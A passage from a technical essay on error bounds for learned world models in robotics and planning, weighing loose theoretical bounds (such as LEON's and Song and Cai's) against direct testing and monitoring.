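ε is the largest error in the network's rate of change, L is the Lipschitz constant of that rate, and C limits how quickly the true rate of change can vary. With ε = 0.01, C = 0.1 and the eight updates LEON uses, the bound is 0.028 for L = 1 and 36 for L = 10.

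The paper states that no values of ε, L or C are available for a trained network, so the estimate does not certify such a network's accuracy or stability. The estimate also leaves out errors from learning the latent state, training the network's parameters and turning the latent state back into a prediction.

On a set of robot manipulation tasks, LEON raised average success from 97.9% to 99.0% in one system and from 98.1% to 98.8% in another. These results support the design, but the physical derivation behind it excludes impacts and changes of contact. Manipulation tasks depend on both, since both occur when a robot picks up an object.

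Monitoring can reveal some broken assumptions after deployment. In the two-state machine, consecutive reports should agree about 70% of the time. If the switching probability rose to 0.5, agreement would fall to 50%, and an evaluator would probably notice within a hundred reports. Until then, an agent that kept betting would lose 0.2 per bet compared with passing. A broken sensor would cause the same drop in agreement, so the evaluator could not tell from the agreement rate alone which assumption had failed.

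A designer can also change the environment and measure the errors again, though this covers only the changes the designer thought to try. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) tests latent world models with objects whose mass, damping or shape differs from the training conditions, and compares frozen models with models that keep adapting during use.

### When a loose bound is still useful

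The best argument for keeping a loose bound is that it can show which error to reduce. In the example for LEON, doubling the number of updates from 8 to 16 lowers the bound by only 19%, and no number of updates can lower it by more than 38%, because the rest comes from ε. A designer should therefore improve the learned rate of change first. This conclusion requires rough values for ε and C, but not for L, which multiplies both terms.

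A bound can also predict how errors will grow. Song and Cai's formula implies that errors can spread faster in graphs with more connections. When they raised the probability of a connection between two nodes from 0.02 to 0.20, the simplest network's squared error after 32 steps rose from 0.2 to 2 × 10³¹. The errors of two other networks stayed between about 0.0004 and 0.0006 across that range. The bound identified a real risk, but tests were needed to find out which networks it affected.

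Ranking agents by their bounds is harder to justify, because lowering the bound on lost value can make an agent in the two-state machine earn less. A test of a theorem may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Song and Cai report that in all 108 models trained to predict changing connections, the growth constant was higher with node and connection errors together than with either alone. But their formula guarantees this result for any model in which each kind of error affects the other, so no such model could have failed the test.

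Direct tests measure the agent that will be deployed, including effects that a theorem leaves out. They are better evidence of ordinary performance than a bound is, provided they run the planner at its full search budget and include some changes to the environment. They can't rule out a rare disaster, so where that matters, the designer needs a worst-case bound with certified constants or a safeguard that works even if the world model is wrong.
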